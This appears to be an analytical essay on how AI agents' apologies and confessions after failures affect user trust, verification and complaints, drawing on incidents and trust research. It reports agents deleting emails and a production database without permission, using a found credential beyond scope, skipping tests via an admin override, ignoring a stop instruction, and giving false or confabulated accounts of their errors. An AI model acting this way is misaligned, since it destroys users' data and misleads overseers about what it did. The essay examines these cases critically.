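When she confronted the agent, it admitted that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails without her approval. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes its reply, which included "You're right to be upset" and "I'm sorry. It won't happen again." The agent also said it had saved a firm rule to its memory to show her the plan and get her explicit approval before acting.

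The new rule was more than a verbal promise, because OpenClaw can edit a file called MEMORY.md. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the contents of that file in effect survive compaction, whereas an instruction given in the chat may not. The rule addressed the cause that Yue had identified, but it didn't restore the emails already in the trash, and the agent was still just as able to delete more. Yue had stopped the deletions herself. Readers also told her that OpenClaw's code contains a hard-wired stop command, which she could have triggered by sending only the word "stop".

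Two months later, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental firms. Its founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a problem with login credentials. It searched for another credential, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. The volume held both the live data and its backups, and the deletion took nine seconds.

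When asked why, the agent wrote what Crane calls a confession. "I violated every principle I was given," it said, and it listed its failings, including guessing instead of verifying and running a destructive command nobody had requested. The message could not restore the data, because Railway's API offered no way to undo the deletion. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

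Railway made the real fix. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab, reports that the company recovered all the data and changed the interface so that deletions stay reversible for 48 hours, as they already were for people using its website. It also delayed the deletion of backups. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about the credential. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what such a credential could do. Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed, but that the process for creating them did not make the choice obvious.

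Landymore's *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database* compares the affair with an earlier one involving Replit, another AI programming service. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. In messages Lemkin posted, the agent called the deletion a catastrophic failure on its part and said it had panicked. It also told him that he could not restore the data by rolling back the database, but he tried it and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and build a mode that let users plan with the agent without letting it touch their code.

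In all three cases the agent accepted blame readily and fully. Yue stopped the deletions by killing the agent's processes on its host computer. Railway's staff recovered the PocketOS data and rewrote the interface. Lemkin recovered his own data by ignoring what the agent had told him.

### What a promise can bind

A promise binds a person partly because the person remembers it and will have to answer for breaking it. A language model learns during training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers called weights, and an ordinary conversation doesn't change them. "I'll be more careful in future" becomes part of the conversation's text and may influence later replies in that conversation, for as long as the system still feeds the text to the model. When the next customer asks the shop's chatbot about returning a coat, the chatbot starts from the same weights and instructions and gives the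 60-day answer again.

For the promise to help that customer, someone has to change something outside the conversation. The shop could correct the policy document that the chatbot reads, or the developer could retrain the model. An agent's promise might also take effect through changes to its memory, its permissions or the code of the programs it uses.

Memory is the weakest of these, because a saved note is only more text for the model to read. *Memory Isn't Learning* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes building an app with Anthropic's Claude, which could save lessons to disk and read them back at the start of each session. Claude put a change into the app without waiting for the automated tests, then apologised. In the same session it changed the main version of the code directly, skipping review. It apologised again and saved a note telling itself not to do that. It had taken similar shortcuts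 some days before but had saved no lesson from them. Meiklejohn's own file of standing rules had meanwhile grown past 500 lines, most of them a response to some earlier failure.

Meiklejohn counted no mistakes that the memory system had prevented. That count is probably too low, since a prevented mistake leaves nothing to count, and it reflects one developer's experience with one project. But models can clearly break an instruction that is in their context. Crane cites a case from December 2025 in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction and immediately ran more commands.

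Permissions restrict what an agent can do regardless of what it writes. Claude could skip the tests on Meiklejohn's project because it had access to an administrator's override. Without that access, the attempt would have failed, and no apology or note would have been needed. An OpenClaw agent that can read email but not delete it cannot empty an inbox, no matter how much of the conversation it loses. Crane calls the written instructions that companies give their agents "advisory, not enforcing", and he wants the systems that carry out the agent's commands to do the enforcing.

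Code can also make a mistake easier to undo or catch. Railway's 48-hour delay works even if an agent misunderstands everything it has read. On Meiklejohn's project, a feature meant to mark concerts as live kept breaking because of the same date-handling error. After repeated failed fixes, the project gained tests that put a concert into a real database and checked whether its status changed. Those tests will fail if the error comes back, as long as nobody skips them.

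A user who receives a promise can ask what has changed and where. "I have saved a rule" is a better answer than "I'll be more careful", and the user can open the file to check it. "I no longer have permission to delete" is better still, if whoever controls the permissions confirms it, since an agent can write any of these sentences without having done anything.

### Confessions as evidence

Crane presents his agent's confession as proof of what went wrong, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing". Parts of such a confession can be quite reliable. A model can usually reread the commands it ran and the rules it was given, and list where they conflict. Its explanation of why it acted is less reliable, because the model composes it afterwards to fit a conversation that now includes an angry user's question.

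When Yue asked OpenClaw, for example, whether it remembered her instruction not to act without approval, it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." If compaction, the software's shortening of long conversations, had removed the instruction, as she believed, the agent could not see the rule when it deleted the emails. Her question restated the rule, which is enough to explain the answer. Someone who believed the confession would investigate why the agent disobeys, when the fault may lie in compaction.

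Another exchange in Erdal's collection shows how readily a model adopts the motive a user suggests. The user had told the chatbot to play an unrestricted character who must make up answers when it did not know them, and it produced several web links that did not work. "Are these fake websites you made?" the user asked. "You got me there!" the chatbot replied, and apologised for misleading the user. The links were indeed invented, though the user's instructions had invited this. The owner of the Acer laptop, who also received a dead link but did not ask whether it was fake, was given the innocent excuse that the link might have changed, rather than a confession of deceit.

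Lemkin could test the Replit agent's claim about the rollback, and it was false. A less persistent customer might have believed it and given up on the data. No one could test the agent's claim that it had panicked. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* asks how anyone who had just watched a chatbot make a major mistake could expect it to assign blame accurately. Landymore similarly warns that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself.

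A confession can mislead by taking too much blame as well as too little. In the statement Crane quotes, the PocketOS agent describes only its own guesses and omissions. It does not mention that the credential was far too powerful or that Railway's interface deleted live data immediately and irreversibly, the weaknesses that people later addressed. Crane noticed them himself and devoted much of his post to them, but a customer with less technical knowledge might have accepted the confession and looked no further.

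*The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a talk in which Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, discussed Yue's inbox. She used the term "accountability laundering" for companies excusing themselves by saying that the algorithm did it. An agent that volunteers to take the blame makes this excuse easier to offer, although neither Railway nor Replit relied on it here. Crawford proposes auditing the whole chain of an agent's actions, which would draw on logs of what happened.

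### The users who never posted

None of these apologies kept the user quiet. Yue's post had close to 10 million views by early March, according to Ahmed, and Crane and Lemkin also took their cases to the public. But these cases are known because the users went public, so they don't show that such apologies are harmless. Someone whose agent deleted a few files, apologised and promised to do better may have just carried on. If apologies have placated some users in this way, those cases would have gone unreported.

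These three users were also unusually well placed to object. Yue works in AI safety, Crane and Lemkin run software businesses, and all of them could reach the people responsible or a large audience. Even so, formal records can lag well behind the publicity. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates Yue's case to 23 February, but its editors created the entry only on 18 June, from a single news report. An ordinary user with a smaller loss would have been much less likely to appear there.

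WildChat avoids part of this problem because its users were having ordinary conversations and had not set out to publicise a failure. But Erdal looked for conversations in which the user objected, received a reply and then objected again, which excluded anyone who accepted the first apology. Erdal also found 19 of the 24 conversations by searching for apologies in consecutive replies, so the collection cannot show how often chatbots apologise or how often apologies work.

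## What an apology does to trust in an AI system

A user who accepts an apology may come to trust the system more than it deserves. She will then check less of its output and notice fewer of its later mistakes, so the apology can prevent future objections as well as end the current one.

Researchers mostly take their definition of trust from Lee and See's (2004) work on automation. Trust is the attitude that a system will help someone achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is acting on the system's output. Someone whose trust is poorly calibrated, meaning it doesn't match the system's reliability, may accept wrong answers (over-reliance) or reject right ones (under-reliance).

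Suppose a shop's chatbot answers 70% of questions correctly, but a customer believes it gets 90% right. She catches it in a mistake and lowers her estimate to 70%, the correct figure. The chatbot then apologises warmly, and her estimate rises to 85%. The chatbot is no more accurate than before, so the apology has restored 15 of the 20 percentage points of excess trust that the mistake had removed.

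Those 15 points can change what she does. Say that checking an answer with the shop always reveals the truth and costs her £2 worth of time, while acting on a wrong answer costs her £10 on average. If she thinks an answer has a probability p of being right, checking is worthwhile when

10 × (1 − p) > 2, or p < 0.8

The customer checks the AI's answers if she thinks 70% of them are right, but not if she thinks 85% are. Checking 100 answers would cost her £200. At 85% she expects 15 wrong answers and a loss of £150, so she trusts them all. In fact 30 are wrong, and acting on them loses her £300. The shop loses too, because she could have reported all 30 errors if she had checked, and now she finds only those that cause visible trouble.

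If the chatbot apologises as readily when a fault remains as when someone has fixed it, the apology is no evidence about the next answer, and her estimate should stay at 70%. Learning that the shop had corrected the policy document the chatbot reads would justify more trust.

### The parts of an apology

In *I Was Wrong* (2008), the philosopher Nick Smith describes an ideal he calls the categorical apology. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) summarises its twelve features. The person apologising sets out the facts, accepts responsibility, is the right person to take the blame, and names each harm instead of apologising for a smaller one. They identify the moral principle they broke, share the victim's commitment to it, treat the victim as a moral agent and attach no conditions. They address the victim directly, commit to reform, mean what they say and feel fitting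 emotions, such as sorrow or guilt.

An apology can lack many of these elements and still count as one. The facts and the reform matter most for judging how much to trust the system, because they bear on how it will perform next time. Expressions of remorse are some evidence that a person will take more care, but much weaker evidence that a chatbot will.

Ashktorab and colleagues distinguish three types of apology. A rote apology is a stock phrase, an empathic apology expresses regret and sympathy for the harm, and an explanatory apology tells the user how the mistake happened. A chatbot that misquoted the deadline for returning a coat could say "I'm sorry" (rote), "I'm so sorry, losing £120 must be upsetting" (empathic) or "I'm sorry, I gave you the deadline for Christmas gifts" (explanatory). If the explanation is true, it would help the customer judge which other answers to doubt.

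### Which apologies people prefer

Ashktorab and colleagues tested these types on 162 people recruited online. Participants read three conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, Alice says she likes solving problems and working in teams. The chatbot suggests nursing or teaching, and she asks whether it would have suggested the same to a boy. In another, the chatbot cites a paper that does not exist. In the third, it gives the wrong time for a reservation, apparently because of a time-zone error.

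After each mistake, participants saw two possible replies, with different apologies but the same correction, and chose the one they preferred. They compared every pair of types for every mistake, making nine choices in all. The results varied with the mistake:

| Chatbot's mistake | What participants preferred |
|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory over empathic, and both over rote |
| Biased career advice | Empathic over both explanatory and rote |
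| Invented paper | No statistically significant preference |

Explanatory apologies did best overall. About half of the people who chose one said they valued the explanation, while 61% of those who chose a rote apology liked its brevity. But among people who rejected an explanatory apology, 19% cited unnecessary detail and 12% said it made excuses or shifted blame. Some thought that blaming stereotypes in the training data excused the chatbot's sexism. Under 2% called the explanatory apology placating or patronising.

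These preferences provide little evidence about placation, because the researchers chose only mistakes that the chatbot went on to correct. Every conversation ended with Alice replying, "Yes, that sounds right. Thank you!" Participants never saw an eloquent apology that left the mistake in place, or a correction without an apology. They also only picked the reply they liked better, so the results cannot show which apology would have led them to check the next answer or report the mistake.

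In the explanatory version of the apology for the invented paper, the chatbot says that it generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. That is a good reason to look up every reference it gives. Alice looked up the first reference, but when the chatbot offers another, she thanks it and accepts the reference without checking. The second paper exists, but she couldn't have known that from the apology.

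### What researchers measure

Most experiments on AI apologies have similar gaps. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 85 works published between 2020 and 2023, 66 of which reported research with human participants. Researchers measured trust more than any other outcome, often by questionnaire. They also asked participants whether they were satisfied, liked the system, forgave it or would use it again.

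Fratczak and colleagues (2021) measured stress through changes in the skin's electrical activity during an industrial task in which a robot moved suddenly and collided with the participant. If the robot apologised, people recovered faster and reacted with less stress when it later made another unexpected movement. Staying calm helped them work, but it would make them safer only if the robot had become less likely to hit them.

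Researchers rarely asked whether people ended up with an accurate idea of what the system could do. Harland and colleagues found one measure of this, by Jensen and Khan (2022), which compared people's trusting behaviour with the system's capability. Harland and colleagues warn that good feeling without information can inflate expectations and lead to overtrust. Their list of outcomes includes blame, forgiveness and compliance with the system's advice, but does not include reporting the fault.

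The review also describes experiments that nearly isolate the effect of the word "sorry". People reported more trust after messages such as "Sorry, an error occurred" than after the same message without the apology, and in one experiment they also acted with more trust. Both versions give the same information about the system's reliability, so the extra trust was not based on evidence. It may still have brought some people's trust closer to what the system deserved, if the error had made them too wary. Comparisons between apologies and denials of responsibility gave mixed results.

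Vagueness may even help an apology restore trust. In robotics, *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022) defines an apology as remorse combined with an explicit or implicit admission of guilt. Rogers, Webber and Howard (2023) studied apologies from a robot that had deceived people, and the one that didn't admit to lying reportedly restored the most trust. Someone who hears only "I'm sorry" can suppose that the robot made an honest mistake, whereas a confession of lying gives them a reason to doubt whatever it says next. If this explanation is right, the apology that restores the most trust could also leave people the least well informed.

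Newer work may not have closed the gap. In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust* (2026), Kim, Cha and Jo plan to test whether a warehouse robot should apologise with a joke. They will ask participants about their trust, their experience and whether they would use the robot again.

### Apologies during a fire alarm

A few robotics experiments have measured what people do after a robot apologizes. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) built a simulated office in which a robot guided each participant to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route. A fire alarm then sounded, and the participant had 30 seconds to get out. They could follow the robot to an unmarked exit, follow a sign to another exit about as far away, or go back the way they came.

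In the emergency, 71% of people followed the robot if it had guided them well earlier, compared with 24% if it had taken them on a roundabout route. Apologising or promising to do better straight after the bad guidance made no significant difference. When the robot apologised or promised during the emergency instead, about as many people followed it as had followed the efficient robot. An empty speech bubble had no significant effect, so the apologies and promises did not work just by attracting attention.

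In another version the robot said "This exit is closer", which also regained people's trust, but the exit was about as far away as the marked one. Participants did not try to check the claim, though they had little chance to in 30 seconds.

*When Should a Robot Apologize?* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) repeated the test of timing. After an early message, 7 of 31 people (23%) followed the robot, compared with 23 of 33 (70%) after a late one. Showing the late message for only three seconds reduced the figure to 53%. When the researchers removed the emergency and just asked people to leave the building, 42% followed after an early message and 50% after a late one, a difference that could easily be chance.

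The robot had guided people equally badly before both messages, so its earlier performance cannot explain the gap between 23% and 70%. But Nayyar and Wagner excluded 234 of their 558 participants for failing to identify the robot's message afterwards, and Robinette and colleagues made similar exclusions, so the results describe people who noticed the apology. Following the robot also did them no harm, because its exit was as good as the marked one. The experiments show that an apology can increase reliance without new evidence that the robot is reliable, but they do not show that it leads people into danger.

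A chatbot usually apologises straight after the user objects, and often just before she decides whether to accept the new answer or keep pressing. The apology therefore shares the timing that failed in these experiments, but it also resembles the robot's late message because it comes close to the next decision. Nobody in the experiments was talking to a language model, though.

People may over-rely on a robot even without much persuasion. The trade news site I-Connect007 reported that when Robinette and colleagues staged an emergency with a physical robot, all the volunteers followed it, no matter how well it had performed before. The researchers suspected that people saw the robot as an authority figure.

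Repeated failures seem to limit how much trust an apology can restore. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes tests in which a robot failed several times and no repair strategy brought trust back to its original level. Users who often catch a chatbot's mistakes may therefore lose trust in it despite its apologies. Inflated trust could last longer where users seldom notice the mistakes.

### Warmth and the decision to check

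A chatbot can also soothe users through its general manner. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested whether warmth makes people less likely to check a language model's answers. They gave 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, and three of the six answers were wrong.

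Some participants used a neutral chatbot. The others used a warm one, which gave the same prepared answers but began with "Amazing question!", added emojis and offered to explore the topic further. Everyone could search the web or consult other AI systems, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. Because the content was the same, the experiment shows how warmth affects readers, separately from the extra errors that training a model to be warm can cause.

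Warmth made no detectable difference to whether people consulted other sources. Checking seemed to be a personal habit, since 82 people opened at least one page that was not an AI tool on all six questions and 63 never opened one. But warmth roughly doubled the odds that users agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers (log-odds coefficient 0.72). People may therefore check as often as before and still side with a friendly chatbot when sources conflict.

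Yazan and colleagues emphasise that this effect was significant only for wrong answers. But for right answers, warmth still multiplied the odds by about 1.9, a result that narrowly missed significance, so warmth may make people more agreeable whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Warmth also did not significantly reduce the number of correct choices when the chatbot was wrong. Because the warmth came with the first answer rather than after an objection, applying the result to apologies is an inference.

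Participants who said they trusted chatbots were much less likely to open other sources. This fits the concern that people will check an AI's answers less if its apology raises their trust. But participants answered the trust questions after the task, and some may have reported low trust because they had just checked answers and found them wrong.

*Verification Without Distrust* (Pyae, 2026) surveyed 153 people, most of whom used chatbots every day, and found almost no correlation between trusting a chatbot's answers and double-checking them (0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.17). Of those surveyed, 67% said they double-checked information before acting on it, and 37% said they generally trusted the answers. Pyae argues that checking is a routine part of using a chatbot and compatible with trust, and that designers should support it instead of trying to make it unnecessary.

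The survey measured trust and checking with one question each, and most respondents were students, mainly in computing or engineering. People may also overstate how much they check. When Pyae removed five respondents who gave the same answer to every question, the correlation between trust and checking became −0.12. That is still compatible with no link, or with a modest tendency for trusting users to check less.

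A misleading apology does less damage when people check answers out of habit. The customer who phones the shop after every answer will find all 30 errors whether she trusts the chatbot or not. But the check has to be good enough to expose the error, and in Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. Someone who can act on the error also has to hear about it. In Pyae's survey, 74% felt comfortable telling a chatbot it was wrong, but that doesn't by itself report the error to anyone who can fix it.

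### When an apology corrects distrust

Sometimes an apology brings trust closer to the system's actual reliability. People can overreact to a single failure, and they may have done so when one bad route cut the share who followed the robot from 71% to 24%. Pyae points to research on "algorithm aversion", in which people abandon an algorithm after seeing it fail, even though it outperforms the human alternative.

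Suppose a different shop's chatbot is right 98% of the time. It gives a customer 49 correct answers and then a wrong one. Her experience still supports an estimate of about 98%, but she is annoyed and lowers her estimate to 70%. She starts spending £2 to check each answer, which avoids an average loss of 20p. An apology that raised her estimate to 85% would save her money by ending the checks, even if it contained no information. The same apology would mislead a customer of the chatbot that is right only 70% of the time, and neither customer can tell from the wording which chatbot she has.

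A true explanation could help both of them. Suppose the less reliable chatbot is right 90% of the time about ordinary purchases, which account for three-quarters of questions, and 10% of the time about sale items, which account for the rest. Overall, it is still right 70% of the time. If it explains that it has no information about sale items, its accuracy stays the same, but the customer can check only those answers. Over 100 questions, she would lose an average of £125, made up of £50 for 25 checks and £75 from errors about ordinary purchases. Checking everything would cost her £200, and checking nothing would cost an average of £300.

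*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on how people handle mistakes by AI systems. General warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately across three kinds of task. Harland and colleagues cite an experiment in which apologies designed to calibrate trust reduced both inappropriate compliance and users' frustration.

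But explanations can also inflate trust. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. They suggest that an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check. An apology that includes a plausible but false account of the error might have the same effect.

*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) contrasts two replies from a robot that has made a wrong delivery. In one, the robot only apologizes and promises that the mistake won't happen again. In the other, it attributes the error to a smudge on its cameras and says that a staff member has cleaned the lens. The second reply gives a cause and a repair, so somebody can check both. But a language model could invent them, so for such explanations to improve calibration, the operator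 has to take them from an error log or from whoever investigated the fault.

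## How calming and persuasion reduce the will to act

After a user catches a chatbot in a mistake, the chatbot's reply can weaken her will to do anything about it. The reply can make her less angry, so that she still thinks the chatbot was wrong but no longer cares enough to pursue the matter, or it can convince her that nothing went wrong.

When the customer who lost £120 on her coat objects, the chatbot might sympathise and say that mix-ups happen to everyone and she will soon have forgotten this one. If that calms her, she lets the error go even though she knows about it. The chatbot might instead claim, falsely, that the 60-day limit applies only to full-price coats and that hers was in the sale. Believing this, she would blame herself for misreading the rules and see no error to report.

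Most research on these effects is about politics and relations between social groups. Where language models are included, they are mainly used to persuade people, and the participants were not complaining about an AI system's mistakes.

### Why anger leads people to act

An angry person usually believes that someone has behaved wrongly and feels an urge to put it right. The urge matters because much of the benefit of a complaint goes to other people, so a user who considered only what she would gain would often stay silent.

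Political psychologists study a similar problem, since one person's protest or donation rarely changes a policy. *Using Reappraisal to Regulate Negative Emotion After the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* (Ford, Feinberg and colleagues, 2018) reviews evidence that people who react more strongly to an injustice emotionally are more likely to sign petitions, attend rallies and give time or money. It cites a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) in which such emotions typically predicted political action better than the judgement that something was unjust. A customer could likewise be certain that the chatbot misled her and still do nothing.

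Ford and colleagues saw the same pattern when they showed news footage of Donald Trump to people who had voted against him. Viewers whose anger was one standard deviation higher planned 0.20 to 0.29 standard deviations more political action, depending on the sample. A combined score for shame, disgust, regret, sadness and worry predicted action about as well as anger did. Relieving a user's worry might therefore weaken her resolve as much as relieving her anger.

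### Feeling better and doing less

If negative emotion drives action, relieving it should reduce action. Ford and colleagues tested this with reappraisal, which means changing how one thinks about a situation to make it less upsetting. They studied six samples totalling 1,552 people who had voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016. In every sample, people who reappraised more, or more successfully, reported or planned less political action. On average, people one standard deviation higher in reappraisal were 0.21 standard deviations lower in action, or 0.16 after adjusting for how liberal they were.

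Ford and colleagues asked people separately how hard they had tried to feel better by reappraising and how well they had succeeded. When both were taken into account, only success predicted less action. If that carries over to chatbots, a soothing reply that leaves the user as angry as before would do little to stop her from complaining.

In most of the samples, people reported only what they planned to do, but in one, 145 people also reported two months later what they had done. Plans predicted behaviour well (a correlation of 0.64), but the correlation between earlier reappraisal and later action was only −0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.07. A statistical model better suited to data in which many people had done nothing found a significant link. The evidence that reappraisal reduces action is therefore weaker than the evidence that it reduces intentions to act.

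Two experiments came closer to showing cause and effect. Ford and colleagues randomly assigned 600 Clinton voters either to reappraise a video about Trump's first 100 days in office or to immerse themselves in their feelings about it. One thought suggested to the reappraisal group was "When we look back on this in 20 years, it will be a blip." Reappraisal lowered negative emotion, which accounted for weaker intentions to act. But because the researchers encouraged the comparison group to feel their emotions fully, the difference may be larger than it would be between a soothed person and an ordinary one.

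*The Political is Personal* (Ford, Feinberg and colleagues, 2023) includes two diary studies. In one, 198 Americans each took part for two weeks, completing 2,167 daily surveys in total. In the other, 811 people completed 12,790 surveys over three weeks in late 2019, during the impeachment inquiry into Trump. Each day, participants described a political event they had been thinking about, then rated their feelings, how well they managed those feelings, their well-being and their motivation to take political action, all on seven-point scales.

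The table shows how psychological well-being and motivation differed on days when a person scored one point above their own average on each item in the left-hand column:

| One point above average | Well-being (198 people) | Motivation (198 people) | Well-being (811 people) | Motivation (811 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | −0.06 | +0.10 | −0.06 | +0.05 |
| Successful reappraisal | +0.07 | −0.07 | +0.04 | −0.02 |
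| Successful distraction | +0.09 | −0.10 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Successful suppression of feelings | +0.04 | −0.05 | +0.02 | −0.01 |

People felt better but less motivated on days when they coped well. All these differences were statistically significant but tiny. In the larger study, someone who reappraised three points more successfully than usual would have been 0.06 points less motivated. Average motivation there was only 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 6, so it had little room to fall. People who were generally good at reappraisal were not significantly less motivated than others in either study, so the diaries provide little evidence that calm people are passive.

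The same paper reports two experiments. In one, 922 people watched either a political television clip or a neutral one. The political clip made viewers angrier, sadder and more worried. On a seven-point scale, it raised motivation to act by 1.27 points among Democrats, 1.13 among Republicans and 0.41 among everyone else. In the other, all 1,277 people watched a political clip, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to reappraise it, distract themselves from it, accept their feelings about it or respond naturally. One suggested reappraisal was that the news media "often blows politics out of proportion".

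Compared with responding naturally, reappraisal lowered motivation by an estimated 0.17 points through reduced anger (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.27). In a separate analysis, the estimated drop through reduced moral outrage was 0.21 points. The two figures overlap, so they can't be added. Both are indirect effects, which estimate the change in motivation that came through emotion rather than the overall difference between the groups. The researchers controlled how people coped but not how angry they became. Someone who cares a lot about politics may be both angrier and more motivated, which could make anger look more important than it is.

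*Correction to Ford et al. (2023)* (2023) changes only the third author's university affiliation, so it does not affect these results. An unofficial copy of the correction's PubMed record is labelled "Retraction of Publication", but the notice retracts nothing and lists no errors in the data.

The trade-off may extend beyond politics. Smith and colleagues propose in *Coping With Health Threats* that people who calm their fear of an illness protect their mental health but may become less likely to take precautions. As with complaints, this would also harm others, because those precautions protect the community too.

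### Coping without losing motivation

Acceptance, which means letting feelings run their course without judging or controlling them, did the least damage to motivation of the ways of coping in *The Political is Personal*. In the larger diary study, people reported slightly better psychological well-being on days when they accepted their feelings more successfully, and their motivation did not detectably change. Their negative emotions did not detectably change either, which may be why they stayed motivated.

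In the experiment, acceptance slightly reduced every negative emotion except worry, and the analysis linked this reduction to a small loss of motivation. So acceptance seems to preserve motivation to the extent that it doesn't reduce anger.

The thoughts people use to calm themselves may also affect whether they act. Ford and colleagues' earlier experiments included "This experience is a wake-up call" as a suggested reappraisal. They removed it from the second version because it might imply a need for action. They did not directly compare it with the thought that events would seem like a blip, but a comforting thought can imply that action is needed. In the University of Toronto's *Too upset to stay engaged?*, Ford suggests that hope, compassion or working in a group might also keep people engaged without relying on negative emotion.

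A chatbot's wording could differ in the same way. "You're right to be annoyed, because I gave you the wrong date" acknowledges the customer's anger without disputing the reason for it. "These things happen, and you'll have forgotten it by next month" encourages her to reappraise the mistake as minor. If the findings carry over to chatbots, the second reply should weaken her will to complain more than the first, even if both are equally kind.

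Calm can change what people want to do as well as how much they want to do it. *Can Emotion Regulation Change Political Attitudes in Intractable Conflicts?* describes an experiment in which Israelis received anger-inducing information about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Those assigned to use reappraisal were more supportive of conciliatory policies and less supportive of aggressive ones than a comparison group. Similarly, a customer who calms down might stop insulting the chatbot and write to the shop instead.

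### When the more powerful side is friendly

People in the reappraisal studies calmed themselves, whereas a chatbot user hears soothing words from the party she is objecting to, which often controls whether she gets a remedy. Research on contact between unequal social groups is a closer comparison in this respect.

Saguy, Tausch and colleagues (2009), in *The Irony of Harmony*, randomly assigned people to groups with more or less power, then had the groups discuss with each other either what they had in common or how they differed. Members of the weaker groups who had talked about common ground expected fairer treatment from the stronger groups, but the stronger groups did not live up to those expectations. The friendly conversation had made people more optimistic without good reason, much as an apology from a chatbot can raise trust in it without making it more reliable.

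Saguy and colleagues also surveyed Arab citizens of Israel, a disadvantaged minority. Those who reported more positive contact with Jews saw them as fairer, and this perception was associated with less support for social change. If a courteous chatbot similarly leads a customer to expect fair treatment from the shop, she may see no need to press for a refund.

Later research found a much weaker and less consistent pattern. *Meta-Analysis of the "Ironic" Effects of Intergroup Contact* (Reimer and Sengupta, 2022) combined 98 studies with 140 samples and 213,085 members of disadvantaged groups. More contact with an advantaged group was associated with slightly less perceived injustice (a correlation of −0.07), less collective action (−0.06) and less support for policies meant to redress inequality (−0.07). If half of all people took collective action, a correlation of −0.06 would mean that about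 47% of those with more contact than average did so, compared with 53% of those with less.

Between 25% and 36% of the studies, depending on the outcome, found that contact was associated with more support for change. Reimer and Sengupta discuss one paper which found that Inuit with more exposure to non-indigenous Canadians perceived greater discrimination than those in relative isolation. Contact can show people how much better others are doing. Negative associations were most consistent, at least for perceived injustice, in studies of adults that measured direct, pleasant contact.

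The average result also has another explanation. People who have more pleasant encounters with an advantaged group tend to have fewer unpleasant ones, and unpleasant encounters make people readier to demand change. When Reimer and Sengupta controlled for negative contact, positive contact was no longer associated with any of the three outcomes. A survey of chatbot users would have the same problem, since those who had friendlier conversations might complain less simply because the chatbot had made fewer mistakes. Saguy and colleagues avoided this problem in their experiment by assigning conversation topics at random, but the effect they found was a rise in expectations.

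### Reasons that explain nothing

A reply can also weaken an objection by giving the user a reason to drop it, and sometimes a reason with almost no content is enough. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), experimenters asked people at a university photocopier to let them go first. Some gave no reason, some said they were in a rush, and some said they had to make copies, which was obvious from the request. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large otherwise.

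| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a large favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "Because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

An empty reason worked as well as a real one when the favour was small, but no better than giving no reason when the favour was large. Langer and colleagues proposed that when little is at stake, people follow a familiar script of agreeing to a request that comes with a reason, and that they pay attention to the reason when agreeing would be a greater burden.

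Only about 15 people in the experiment heard each version of the small request, so the jump from 60% to 93% represents just five more people. If the pattern carries over, though, an empty explanation probably wouldn't satisfy someone who has just lost £120, but it might satisfy a user who has noticed a wrong date in a history answer and has little reason to argue. Developers would then mainly lose reports of errors that are minor for the person who spots them, including some that are serious for somebody else.

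*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for a similar effect in software. Thirty people used a prototype app that recommended food. One group received no explanations, another received real ones, and a third received "placebic" explanations, which sounded like reasons but conveyed no information. People given the empty explanations trusted the app about as much as those given real ones. With about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The participants also had no mistake to object to, so the result bears more on whether people accept recommendations than on whether they drop complaints.

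### How language models persuade

Language models can offer much more than an empty reason. The largest study of their persuasiveness is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in 2025. In three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. The researchers measured how much people's agreement with those positions changed, and used software to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

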